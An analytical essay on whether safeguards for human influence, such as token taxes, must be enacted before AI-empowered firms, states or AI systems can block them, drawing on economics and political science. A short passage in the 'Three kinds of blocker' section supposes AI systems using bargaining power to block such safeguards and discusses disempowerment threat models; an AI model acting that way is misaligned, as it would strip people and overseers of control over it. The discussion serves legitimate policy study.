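# Must safeguards for human influence come before AI-empowered actors can block them?

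## The argument and its premises

According to the closing-window argument, people must soon enact laws protecting their influence over governments, economies and AI development, because their power to enact such laws will shrink. On this view, AI weakens ordinary people and strengthens the firms, states and possibly AI systems that those laws would restrain. The argument grew out of research on AI risk and has since appeared in debates about tax.

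A tax on AI use illustrates the argument. AI companies already count tokens, the units of text their models handle, to bill large customers, as the US congressman Greg Casar pointed out in The American Prospect. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose adding a percentage to that bill at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every dollar of tokens. The tax would fall on final consumers but not on sales between businesses. The country where the customer lives would collect it, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue.

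Irwin and colleagues reason that governments look after citizens partly because they need citizens' work and the taxes on it. In the United States, about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). If AI takes over the work and governments raise their money by taxing AI instead, they lose that motive, much as some oil-rich states have. Irwin and colleagues therefore conclude that legislators must pass the tax "preemptively before governments lose all incentives to do so".

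Their own design makes that deadline harder to meet. To avoid discouraging innovation, they suggest phasing the tax in only once AI profits reach transformative levels, which is roughly when governments would be losing interest. The two ideas fit together only if a legislature passes the law early and lets it bite later. A bill that Casar and two colleagues introduced in the US House in August 2026, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), works somewhat like this. As Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes it, companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever yields more, while unemployment is 5% or lower. The rates climb if unemployment does, and the money pays for public jobs. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the computer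 scientist Serena Booth said that the tax will raise little if the predicted job losses never come. (It would still collect its 2% or 3% from the start.)

### Gradual disempowerment

The worry that governments will stop needing citizens comes largely from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines take over what people used to do. No AI system has to seize power, or even misbehave, for people to end up unable to command resources or meaningfully affect outcomes.

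Kulveit and colleagues think people keep economies and states roughly in line with their wishes in two ways. People influence them explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, and implicitly because economies and states cannot run without human labour and thought. They suspect the implicit influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent. Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply it without anyone voting for it, because they want to earn a living, and the customer can pay for it because the customer also does useful work for someone. About 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century, so much of what the economy makes is what workers want to buy. If AI does the work, that income goes elsewhere, and production can shift towards what its new recipients want.

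Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice all this and coordinate to stop it, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. For example, if voters try to use the state to protect human jobs, companies that profit from replacing workers have a motive to spend some of those profits on changing policy and public opinion. If they succeed, they replace more workers, earn more, and have more to spend the next time. Decision-makers who resist this pressure are at a disadvantage to those who don't. AI may also give governments more influence over what people believe, which would make coordination even harder.

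This account explains how resistance could fail without establishing that it will. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the scenario underrates resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects mobilisation, counter-mobilisation and possibly major conflict, some of it before the technology arrives, since people act on what they expect of a technology as well as on what it has done to them. That seems right as sociology, but a loud opposition can still lose. If the backlash does come early, someone who believes the time for safeguards is running out would want to legislate while the backlash lasts.

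### Five premises

A safeguard for human influence is a law, institution or right meant to preserve people's ability to steer governments, economies and AI development. Kulveit and colleagues list candidates including duties to keep humans overseeing critical decisions, progressive taxes on AI revenue, limits on AI systems owning assets, and faster and more representative democratic procedures. Political leverage is the ability of ordinary people and their allies to get decision-makers to enact the policies they want, through votes, work, taxes, protest or money. An AI-empowered actor is a firm, state, faction or AI system whose economic, persuasive or coercive power comes largely from AI. Blocking a reform means stopping, weakening, delaying or repealing it.

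The argument then runs:

1. Enacting safeguards for human influence takes political leverage.
2. AI reduces people's political leverage.
3. AI raises the power of actors who would lose from the safeguards.
4. Those actors will use that power to block them.
5. Safeguards that people enact earlier will survive.

Therefore people should enact them early.

Premise 1 would be false if powerful people adopted safeguards without anyone forcing them to, and there is some reason to think they might. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that most people who are powerful today also stand to lose if a tiny group ends up controlling advanced AI. They could agree on limits to protect themselves from each other, though such limits might not do much for everyone else. Popular support is also not the same as leverage. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which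 64% of voters in US battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, but those voters would still need some way to make legislators act.

The claim that AI reduces people's leverage rests mostly on an argument about labour. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, told interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that people's labour is valuable and nobody can confiscate it, but that AI could leave most people with nothing valuable to withhold. She doesn't expect countries like the United States to abolish the vote, but she pictures elections in which all the candidates suit the big technology companies and compete over who offers the nicest handouts, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment.

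The premise would be false if AI gave people as much leverage as it took away, and Hadshar herself raises the possibility that AI tools could let a majority coordinate faster than ever. The premise could also be true in the long run but false for the next several years. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. If leverage tracked wages, workers would have the most leverage partway through the transition, and the advice to act "as early as possible" would be wrong.

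Premise 3 combines two claims, that certain actors gain power from AI and that the safeguards would hurt those same actors. The gains could instead spread widely. 80,000 Hours mentions that commercial competition might keep giving consumers smarter models, and that AI research carried out by AI might not speed up enough to give any one developer a lasting lead. Who gets hurt depends on the safeguard. The losers from taxes are easy to identify, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which Ramzanali reports received $75 billion in US federal tax breaks in 2025. It is much less clear who would lose from better-run public consultations.

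Those who stand to lose from safeguards might not fight them if AI makes everyone so rich that they give up little by sharing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a country leading in AI is better off with a guaranteed 80% of an enormous pie than with an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The average share is the same either way, but the last slices of an enormous pie add little. The reasoning can be extended to firms and the public, but it depends on that 20% chance of losing. A leader who is 99% sure of winning has far less reason to give up a fifth of the pie, so such sharing depends on other people still having leverage, which they will lose under premise 2. The paper also concedes that promises to share are very hard to make credible.

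Some people in the technology business do support taxes on AI. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates has called for a tax on tokens and robots, and that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said his firm would pay a 10% tax on tokens. Neither runs a leading AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they back the proposed taxes, but that is little evidence of their views.

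Premise 5 gets the least attention and may be the weakest. AI-empowered actors strong enough to stop a new law may also be strong enough to repeal an old one. 80,000 Hours makes this point about people in authority, who might remove limits set by others once those limits became inconvenient. Early action helps only if repealing a law is noticeably harder than preventing one, which is often the case. But the more powerful one imagines the future blockers to be, the less that difference matters, so assuming they will be very powerful makes early action seem futile as well as urgent.

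A safeguard can also fail without anyone repealing it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that governments, even well-meaning ones, can expand their own administrative use of AI faster than they can build the rules, staff and remedies to keep it under democratic control. An unchanged safeguard then protects people less each year. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more economic value a limit gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that countries that adopt limits alone may fall behind others.

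### Three kinds of blocker

"AI-empowered actor" covers very different parties. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats people, the state, enterprises and AI as separate holders of power that check one another. Of these, the state, enterprises and AI could each block safeguards for human influence.

Firms are the most familiar example of actors that might block safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues observe that companies building AI already have an incentive to resist some regulation for the sake of future profits, and this incentive doesn't depend on new technology.

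States can block safeguards against their own conduct, such as limits on automated policing, and they can also block safeguards in other states. Irwin and colleagues take seriously the objection that the United States and China could veto a token tax in smaller countries. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues propose that countries act in groups, as the EU did when it passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

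AI systems are the most speculative case. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats people and AI as bargaining parties and concludes that any commitment device people build later is a bargain with a stronger AI. It therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still depends on humans, and preserving people's ability to make AI worse off if bargaining fails. Because the analysis assumes that a more capable AI is more independent and has more bargaining power, it helps work out what follows if time to establish safeguards is running out, but provides little evidence that it is.

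The distinction between these matters because a safeguard against one can help another. Hadshar's example is government oversight of AI companies, which may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to abuse theirs.

### Three conclusions

"Act early" can mean at least three things. The weak conclusion is that safeguards are easier to enact early than late. The strong one is that they will be impossible to enact later. The practical one is that people should prioritize this work over other work.

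The weak conclusion requires only that, on balance, people's leverage falls over time relative to the power of those who would block them. The strong conclusion requires much more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose meaningful influence and that no realistic means of restoring it ever remains. Formal power, which the law assigns, could outlast actual power, which comes from money, organisation or force. A country where elections have stopped mattering would meet the first condition, but not the second if its people could still organise and make elections matter again. 80,000 Hours gives reasons why they might not be able to: in a fully automated economy strikes would be ineffective, and a government of AI systems, unlike a dictator, need not die. But these reasons apply to an extreme end state, and are little evidence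 of whether a tax bill that fails in 2027 could pass in 2032.

Even if the strong conclusion is true, the practical one doesn't follow from it alone. It also depends on what else people could do with the effort, how much damage a hasty law might cause, and whether anyone knows what to enact. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but for now it advises most people to bear the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. It says that the field is young and that badly executed plans could backfire. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps", and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They still think it is possible to intervene now, and that stopgaps could be steps towards something sturdier.

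The token tax shows why the choice of safeguard matters as much as its timing. Suppose Congress passes one early and it survives. The government then draws more and more of its income from AI and passes some of it on to citizens who no longer earn much. Kulveit and colleagues warn that with this kind of redistribution, people come to depend on the state for their living while the state depends less on them. The tax would protect their incomes, but they could still have less say over the government than before.

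## What makes governments and firms answer to people, and how AI could weaken it

People can make a government or firm listen when it needs something they could withhold. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and can threaten those organisations' hold on power, by voting or revolting. If AI brings in the money and does the policing, those organisations have much less reason to look after people.

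### Work, wages and spending

Workers can quit or strike, and a firm that can't easily replace them has to offer them more. Drago and Laine's example is Silicon Valley, where firms competing for programmers paid huge salaries and provided free meals and laundry. AI weakens this bargaining power when it can do the same job for less. Drago and Laine expect large office-based firms to stop hiring juniors before they fire anyone, then to cut jobs at successively higher levels as AI improves. A hiring freeze is hard to fight because the people it hurts don't work at the firm and so can't strike.

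US workers are getting a smaller share of what they produce. Pay and benefits came to 52.8% of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and by the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen by 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). Using a different measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half of US income.

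AI may explain little of this decline. The share stood at 63.9% in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information, so it began falling long before current AI, although over the past year it has fallen at about twice its average pace since then. Firms also still need people's time. Hours worked rose 0.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while output rose 2.5%. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a jobs website, lists AI as one possible reason output grew faster than hours, alongside other efficiency gains and better use of existing staff. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, call AI's economic impact so far disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing.

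If anything, a general strike in 2026 would stop slightly more output than one a year earlier, because each hour of work produces more. Workers seem to have lost income faster than they have lost the ability to cause trouble. (Figures on hours can't reveal whether the threat of replacement already makes people ask for less.)

What people earn also shapes what firms make. US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Customers can boycott a firm or buy something else. If wages disappeared, firms could sell to each other, to governments and to the rich. Drago and Laine imagine an economy where much of the trade excludes ordinary consumers, with states buying control of territory and rich owners perhaps paying for colonies on Mars.

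There is a faint sign of a first step in that direction. After inflation, hourly pay in US businesses fell 0.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Hours worked rose 0.2%, so the total buying power of pay barely changed while output grew. But people also spend income from savings, pensions and benefits, so they can keep some power as consumers after losing their wages, as long as someone keeps paying them that income.

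### Taxes and the oil comparison

Governments that rely on taxes from people's earnings have a reason to build schools, run honest courts and let people start businesses. A rentier state lives mainly off a resource, usually oil, instead of taxing its people, so it has much less reason to do these things. Drago and Laine call the AI version of this problem the intelligence curse, in which states and firms lose their incentive to invest in people once AI can do people's work.

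They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia 75% from oil. If rich countries came to rely as heavily on taxing AI companies as these countries do on oil and mining, the curse would be taking hold. By this test it hasn't started in the United States, where most federal revenue still comes from taxes on labour.

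Researchers disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century on, and did not find that relying more on oil and minerals made a country more authoritarian. If they are right, weak government may have kept other industries from growing in some countries, leaving them dependent on oil, and may also explain why they lack democracy.

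For AI, the most relevant cases are countries that already had working institutions when oil money arrived. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the usual example. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a competent bureaucracy and little corruption, and it put its oil money into a public fund now worth over $300,000 per person. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build safeguards before AI money arrives.

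Norway is a weaker test than it looks, though. If oil brings in about 30% of revenue, the government still gets most of its money elsewhere, so it has always needed its taxpayers. Nobody knows how it would have behaved if oil had brought in 90%. Drago and Laine also think AI would tempt governments more than oil does. Oil runs out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people to run its ministries and army.

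Not all oil-rich dictatorships neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who make this comparison, think oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could spot a revolt coming and could in any case go back to repression once the threat had passed.

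### Soldiers, police and officials

A revolt is more of a threat when the government can't count on its own forces. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that a government that mistreats the population they come from risks a coup, or having its troops stand aside while others overthrow it. Drago and Laine, drawing on McInnes and colleagues, write that bronze weapons were so scarce that a small elite in chariots could dominate. Iron weapons later armed whole infantries, power spread out, and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse that by reducing the number of soldiers a ruler needs, and AI surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grow.

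Some evidence on surveillance comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news from 2014 to 2020 with local security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

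Both might have risen for some other reason, such as a booming local economy, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. Measured this way, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

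It is harder to tell whether the purchases work, because agencies buy more where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how weather that usually favours unrest affected it in different prefectures. Where the agencies had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, this weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had also stocked up on cameras, it had about half the effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. The one-quarter estimate is rough, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about half.

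Security agencies also hired fewer police in the year after buying the AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Firms that won contracts to supply it after local unrest were producing about 49% more software within two years, including some for ordinary businesses, so spending on repression helped fund better AI.

This is good evidence that AI can already make protest harder, but not that it can keep a government in power by itself. Beraja and colleagues don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Unrest that depends on the weather may also be half-hearted, and people with stronger grievances might march despite bad weather and cameras. A government that uses facial recognition also still needs obedient police, because the software can identify an organiser but an officer has to make the arrest.

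Clerks, inspectors and judges have a less visible kind of power. They decide how a law applies to the person in front of them, and they can apply a cruel rule leniently or slowly. Kulveit and colleagues think governments will want AI to take over much of this work, because it would be cheaper and more consistent, and wouldn't build a rival power base or object on grounds of conscience. Citizens could then find it much harder to question a decision or even to understand the law behind it. Losing some of this discretion would do little harm, since officials also use it to take bribes. It is hard to say how far software has replaced officials' judgement by late 2026, because there is no measure of it comparable to the labour share.

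### Could people keep their influence without work?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people will stop earning wages but argues that humanity would keep its economic power. People will still own the chips, robots and companies, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to people. If AI systems do earn wages, it may be so easy to make more of them that competition drives their pay down to the cost of running them. If that doesn't happen, the essay argues, people can tax AI income at over 50%.

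This may be true of people as a whole, but that is little comfort to most of them. The essay itself predicts that wealth and power will concentrate in few hands. Growiec and colleagues explain that this would happen because everyone has one brain, but some people own vastly more capital than others. They cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

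Growiec and colleagues conclude that if AI can do all essential work, only policies that spread the income from capital, such as a basic income funded by capital taxes or a share of capital for everyone, would lastingly reduce inequality. Either policy would need a law that the largest owners of capital have reason to oppose. So people can rely on taxing AI only if they keep the political leverage that AI could weaken.

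The essay also suggests leaving the problem until later, because it would develop slowly and better AI could help to solve it. If everyone were losing power, everyone would want a solution, including those best placed to provide one. But according to the essay, it is much more likely that a small group keeps control. In that case, the people who most want a solution would have lost the means to get it.

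The vote is a better reason for optimism, because people don't have to be economically useful to have one. Most pensioners don't work, yet politicians in democracies are wary of cutting pensions. This suggests that people's influence need not fall as fast as their wages, and that elections could protect them well into a period of widespread job losses.

But pensioners live among people who work. If a government cancelled elections, workers could strike and soldiers could refuse to enforce the decision, which protects pensioners too. Pensioners have also paid contributions for decades, and they have children who would have to support them if the state did not. No democracy has ever had an electorate made up almost entirely of people it doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government with such an electorate could roll back civil liberties with little harm to itself, even if people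 went on voting.

Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios leave out resistance, which could be stronger this time because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals. They may be better placed to organise than the workers displaced by earlier technologies. He points to the US screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, might absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere. He thinks such differences make a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely.

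Resistance may still fail. Jedlička says that when English workers smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, the direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects AI companies to find allies among everyone whose livelihood depends on them. Screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed their scripts. Drago and Laine argue that countries can't freely diverge in how they treat their people, because they have to keep up with rivals.

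### What would go first

Young office workers would probably lose their bargaining power first, because software can do a growing share of their work and firms can stop hiring without anyone's permission. The freedom to protest anonymously could disappear just as early in states that want to remove it, and it was already shrinking in parts of China by 2020. Officials may lose their discretion soon after, because so much of their work is reading and writing.

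People who work with their hands should be able to strike effectively for longer, if robots continue to lag behind software. Consumer spending and tax revenue depend on income across the whole economy, so they would change later still. If US labour's share of output kept falling at the pace of the past year, it would be around 44% in 2036, although AI could make it fall much faster. The last check to weaken would be the ability of soldiers and police to refuse orders, because replacing them takes machines that can physically control a street. A government could therefore spend a long period still needing its people's taxes and its soldiers' obedience, but able to stop most protests before anyone finds out whether the soldiers would obey.

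## How economic power becomes political power

People could keep all the leverage they have now and still lose a fight over safeguards if their opponents grew stronger. AI is making some firms much richer. Wealth doesn't give these firms extra votes, so they have to use their money to influence laws, and researchers disagree about how well that works.

### Why firms organise more easily than the public

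The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. For example, five large US technology companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, an average of $15 billion per company. Divided among roughly 130 million US households, the total comes to a bit less than $600 each. A company can justify hiring many lobbyists to protect $15 billion. A household that spends its weekends campaigning against the tax breaks gains its $600 if the campaign wins, but so does a household that didn't campaign, and one more campaigner hardly changes the odds.

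Olson thought large groups mostly overcome this by compelling people to join, or by giving members benefits that outsiders can't have, such as the insurance some unions provide. He was probably too pessimistic, since environmental groups have recruited millions of people who would have breathed the cleaner air anyway. AI could also let people organise with very little money or effort, as Hadshar suggests, and someone who can join a campaign so easily has less reason to leave it to others. But the firms would have the same tools, and five companies will always find it easier to agree than 130 million households.

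Market power adds to the firms' advantage. ProMarket, a blog connected to the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains that a firm in a competitive market is usually too small to gain much from changing the rules and has no spare profit to spend on trying. A firm with few competitors has the profit and would keep more of the benefit. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) argues that market power makes firms more able to get political power and also increases their need for it. The need presumably grows because these firms have more profit for a government to take away.

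Zingales warns of a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that dominated Renaissance Florence. A firm with high profits spends some of them on politics, gets rules that protect it from competitors or taxes, and so has higher profits to spend next time. Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same loop for firms that profit from replacing workers.

Zingales expects economic power to become political power mainly in concentrated markets, and not inevitably even there. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2018), the outcome depends on six factors outside the market, including the state of the media, the independence of prosecutors and courts, and campaign finance law. For example, independent newspapers can expose bad deals, and independent prosecutors can pursue corrupt ones.

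The theory fits some parts of the AI industry better than others. A few firms dominate AI chips and cloud computing and make large profits. The companies that develop AI models compete harder with each other, so the theory would predict less political spending from them. But the theory leaves out the possibility that a firm spends its investors' money on politics years before it makes a profit.

### What political money buys

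*Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) points out that firms spend far less on politics than they should if money bought laws cheaply. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on US national elections in 1999 and 2000, when the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. If a donation could influence even a small part of that budget, the donor would get a very high return, and others would quickly do the same. Yet campaign giving has not risen much as a share of GDP in over a hundred years.

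Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of whether donations buy legislators' votes, and only about one in four supported the idea. Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes donations look more effective than they are. After controlling for differences between legislators and between their constituents, Ansolabehere and colleagues found little relationship between money and votes. They think most giving is more like a hobby than an investment, and that people give more as their incomes rise.

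That is reassuring about the past, but less so about a world with advanced AI. If people give more when they earn more, and AI concentrates income, political giving will become more concentrated too. The research also predates super PACs, US campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

Donations may also buy access to officials, which doesn't show up in votes. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested this with an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A political organisation emailed 191 congressional offices to request meetings with some of its members who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. It told a randomly chosen third of the offices that these people were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff took part 12.5%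 of the time when the office was told they were donors, compared with 2.4% when it was not.

Because the offices that knew about the donations were chosen at random, nothing else is likely to explain a gap that large. But the percentages represent about eight offices in one group and three in the other, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Kalla and Broockman also measured only who came to the meeting, and a politician can listen to a donor without following the advice.

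In another experiment, reported in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to local governments in five US states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. The two results are compatible. Governments are legally required to answer records requests, and a clerk can do so without giving up anything a politician values. Members of Congress, however, have limited time for meetings, and *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* explains that they favour people who can offer electoral support or useful information about policy.

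Information may give AI companies more political influence than donations do, because few people outside the companies know how the most advanced systems work. A legislator drafting a rule on testing these systems needs expert advice, and the companies can supply it for free. Their advice may be honest and still leave out whatever would hurt them.

The broadest evidence on lobbying comes from Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They identified 98 issues by asking a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had been working on, then followed each issue for up to four years. They interviewed more than 300 people and recorded the money, staff and political connections on each side. The side with more resources won only about half the time. On roughly 60% of the issues, nothing had changed after four years.

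Money may have more influence than the outcomes of these 98 fights suggest. Many had wealthy interests on both sides, such as one industry against another, so their money partly cancelled out. A safeguard that every large AI firm opposed and no other industry cared about would be harder to enact than the average proposal in the sample. The sample also leaves out proposals so hopeless that nobody lobbied for them. Baumgartner and colleagues suspect that existing policy already favored the wealthy when the study began, because they had won many earlier fights.

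The 60% figure is more useful for the closing-window argument. Firms that want to stop a new tax usually need only the status quo to hold, which it normally does, so they can block one without much more power than they have today. If the tax did pass, the same inertia would help protect it.

### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually gets what it wants when an issue has low salience, meaning that voters don't notice or care about it much. Politicians then gain nothing by learning the details and tend to defer to the managers who already know them. Firms also have more say over how the press describes an issue when only specialist reporters cover it, and they often sit on the committees that write the rules.

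Culpepper's main cases are the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. A takeover can decide who controls a country's largest companies, but few voters have thought about takeover law. In each country, the rules followed what its managers wanted, although managers in different countries wanted different things. Executive pay drew much more public attention. Voters were angry about it, so politicians could win support by opposing business, and managers' expertise gave them less influence.

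The few cases compared here differ in more than salience. Takeover rules are also harder to understand than pay. But if salience does matter, that would help explain why studies of money in politics find such mixed results, since they often average over issues that get little public attention and issues that get a lot.

It also complicates the claim that people's chances of passing safeguards will shrink. If AI costs many people their jobs, voters will care more about AI, and firms could lose the advantage they have on issues that get little public attention, even as they grow richer. But voters rarely stay interested in details. A token tax might pass after a loud public campaign, but officials and company lawyers would then settle which tokens count and where a sale takes place. Other safeguards, such as the technical standard a government uses to audit its software, may never get wide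 public attention.

### What governments fear losing

Firms can influence policy without lobbying. Charles Lindblom, another political scientist, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials in a market economy can forbid firms from doing things but can't order them to invest. If a new tax makes investment less attractive, firms build less and hire fewer people, and voters blame the government. Officials who see this coming may drop the tax before anyone complains. The influence a firm has because the economy or the state depends on it is called structural power.

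The threat works only if the firm can afford to carry it out. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014), Culpepper and Raphael Reinke examined why some healthy banks accepted government money and its conditions during the 2008 financial crisis. HSBC could refuse the British government's capital because it earned most of its money outside Britain. The large US banks depended on the American market, so they gave in to the US Treasury.

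Spending on AI looks large enough to intimidate governments. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that investment in US data centres and the equipment inside them is running at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be larger relative to the economy than the US railway or electrification booms. Furman also finds that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. A president who wants to take credit for rising investment therefore has to point to AI.

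Losing the data-centre buildout would hurt much less than these figures suggest. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the extra data-centre spending since mid-2024. By the third quarter of 2026, that spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of it went on imports, which add nothing to US output. The buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom, which makes people feel richer and spend more.

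If the data-centre boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, the model implies that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, "nothing resembling a recession". The Federal Reserve would probably cut interest rates, which would help industries such as housing that the boom has held back. Furman warns that this is only one model. A model built on past data may also miss a financial panic.

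AI firms may get more political influence from their share prices than from their data centres. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out. A tax that cut their share prices by 20% would within days shrink the retirement savings of voters who have never used an AI model, giving them a reason to oppose it.

Debt spreads the dependence further. Van Nieuwerburgh expects capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed $800 billion in 2026, up from $97 billion in 2020. For the first time, this exceeds the cash their businesses bring in, so they have to borrow. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice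 the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

The Bank also puts these companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This figure includes leases, guarantees and purchase commitments, so it is much larger than what they have borrowed so far. The other parties to those contracts all have some reason to oppose a law that would make AI less profitable. But firms with large debts are also easier to threaten, since a government that delays their permits for a year can leave them paying interest on empty buildings.

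Governments do not yet have to worry much about the economy losing access to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper that mostly uses evidence up to June 2026, found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity seem small so far. The economy now depends more on companies building AI than on anyone using it. If hospitals, banks and tax offices come to rely on a few AI suppliers for daily work, those suppliers will be able to threaten to cut off service, which is a stronger threat than cancelling construction. The prospect of such reliance is probably the best reason to expect the firms' structural power to grow.

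### The Pentagon and Anthropic

So far, governments can threaten firms too. A commentary from AIER, a free-market research institute, objects that Zingales overlooks the possibility of governments taking effective control of companies. The US Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, shows how far a government can go when an AI firm refuses its demands.

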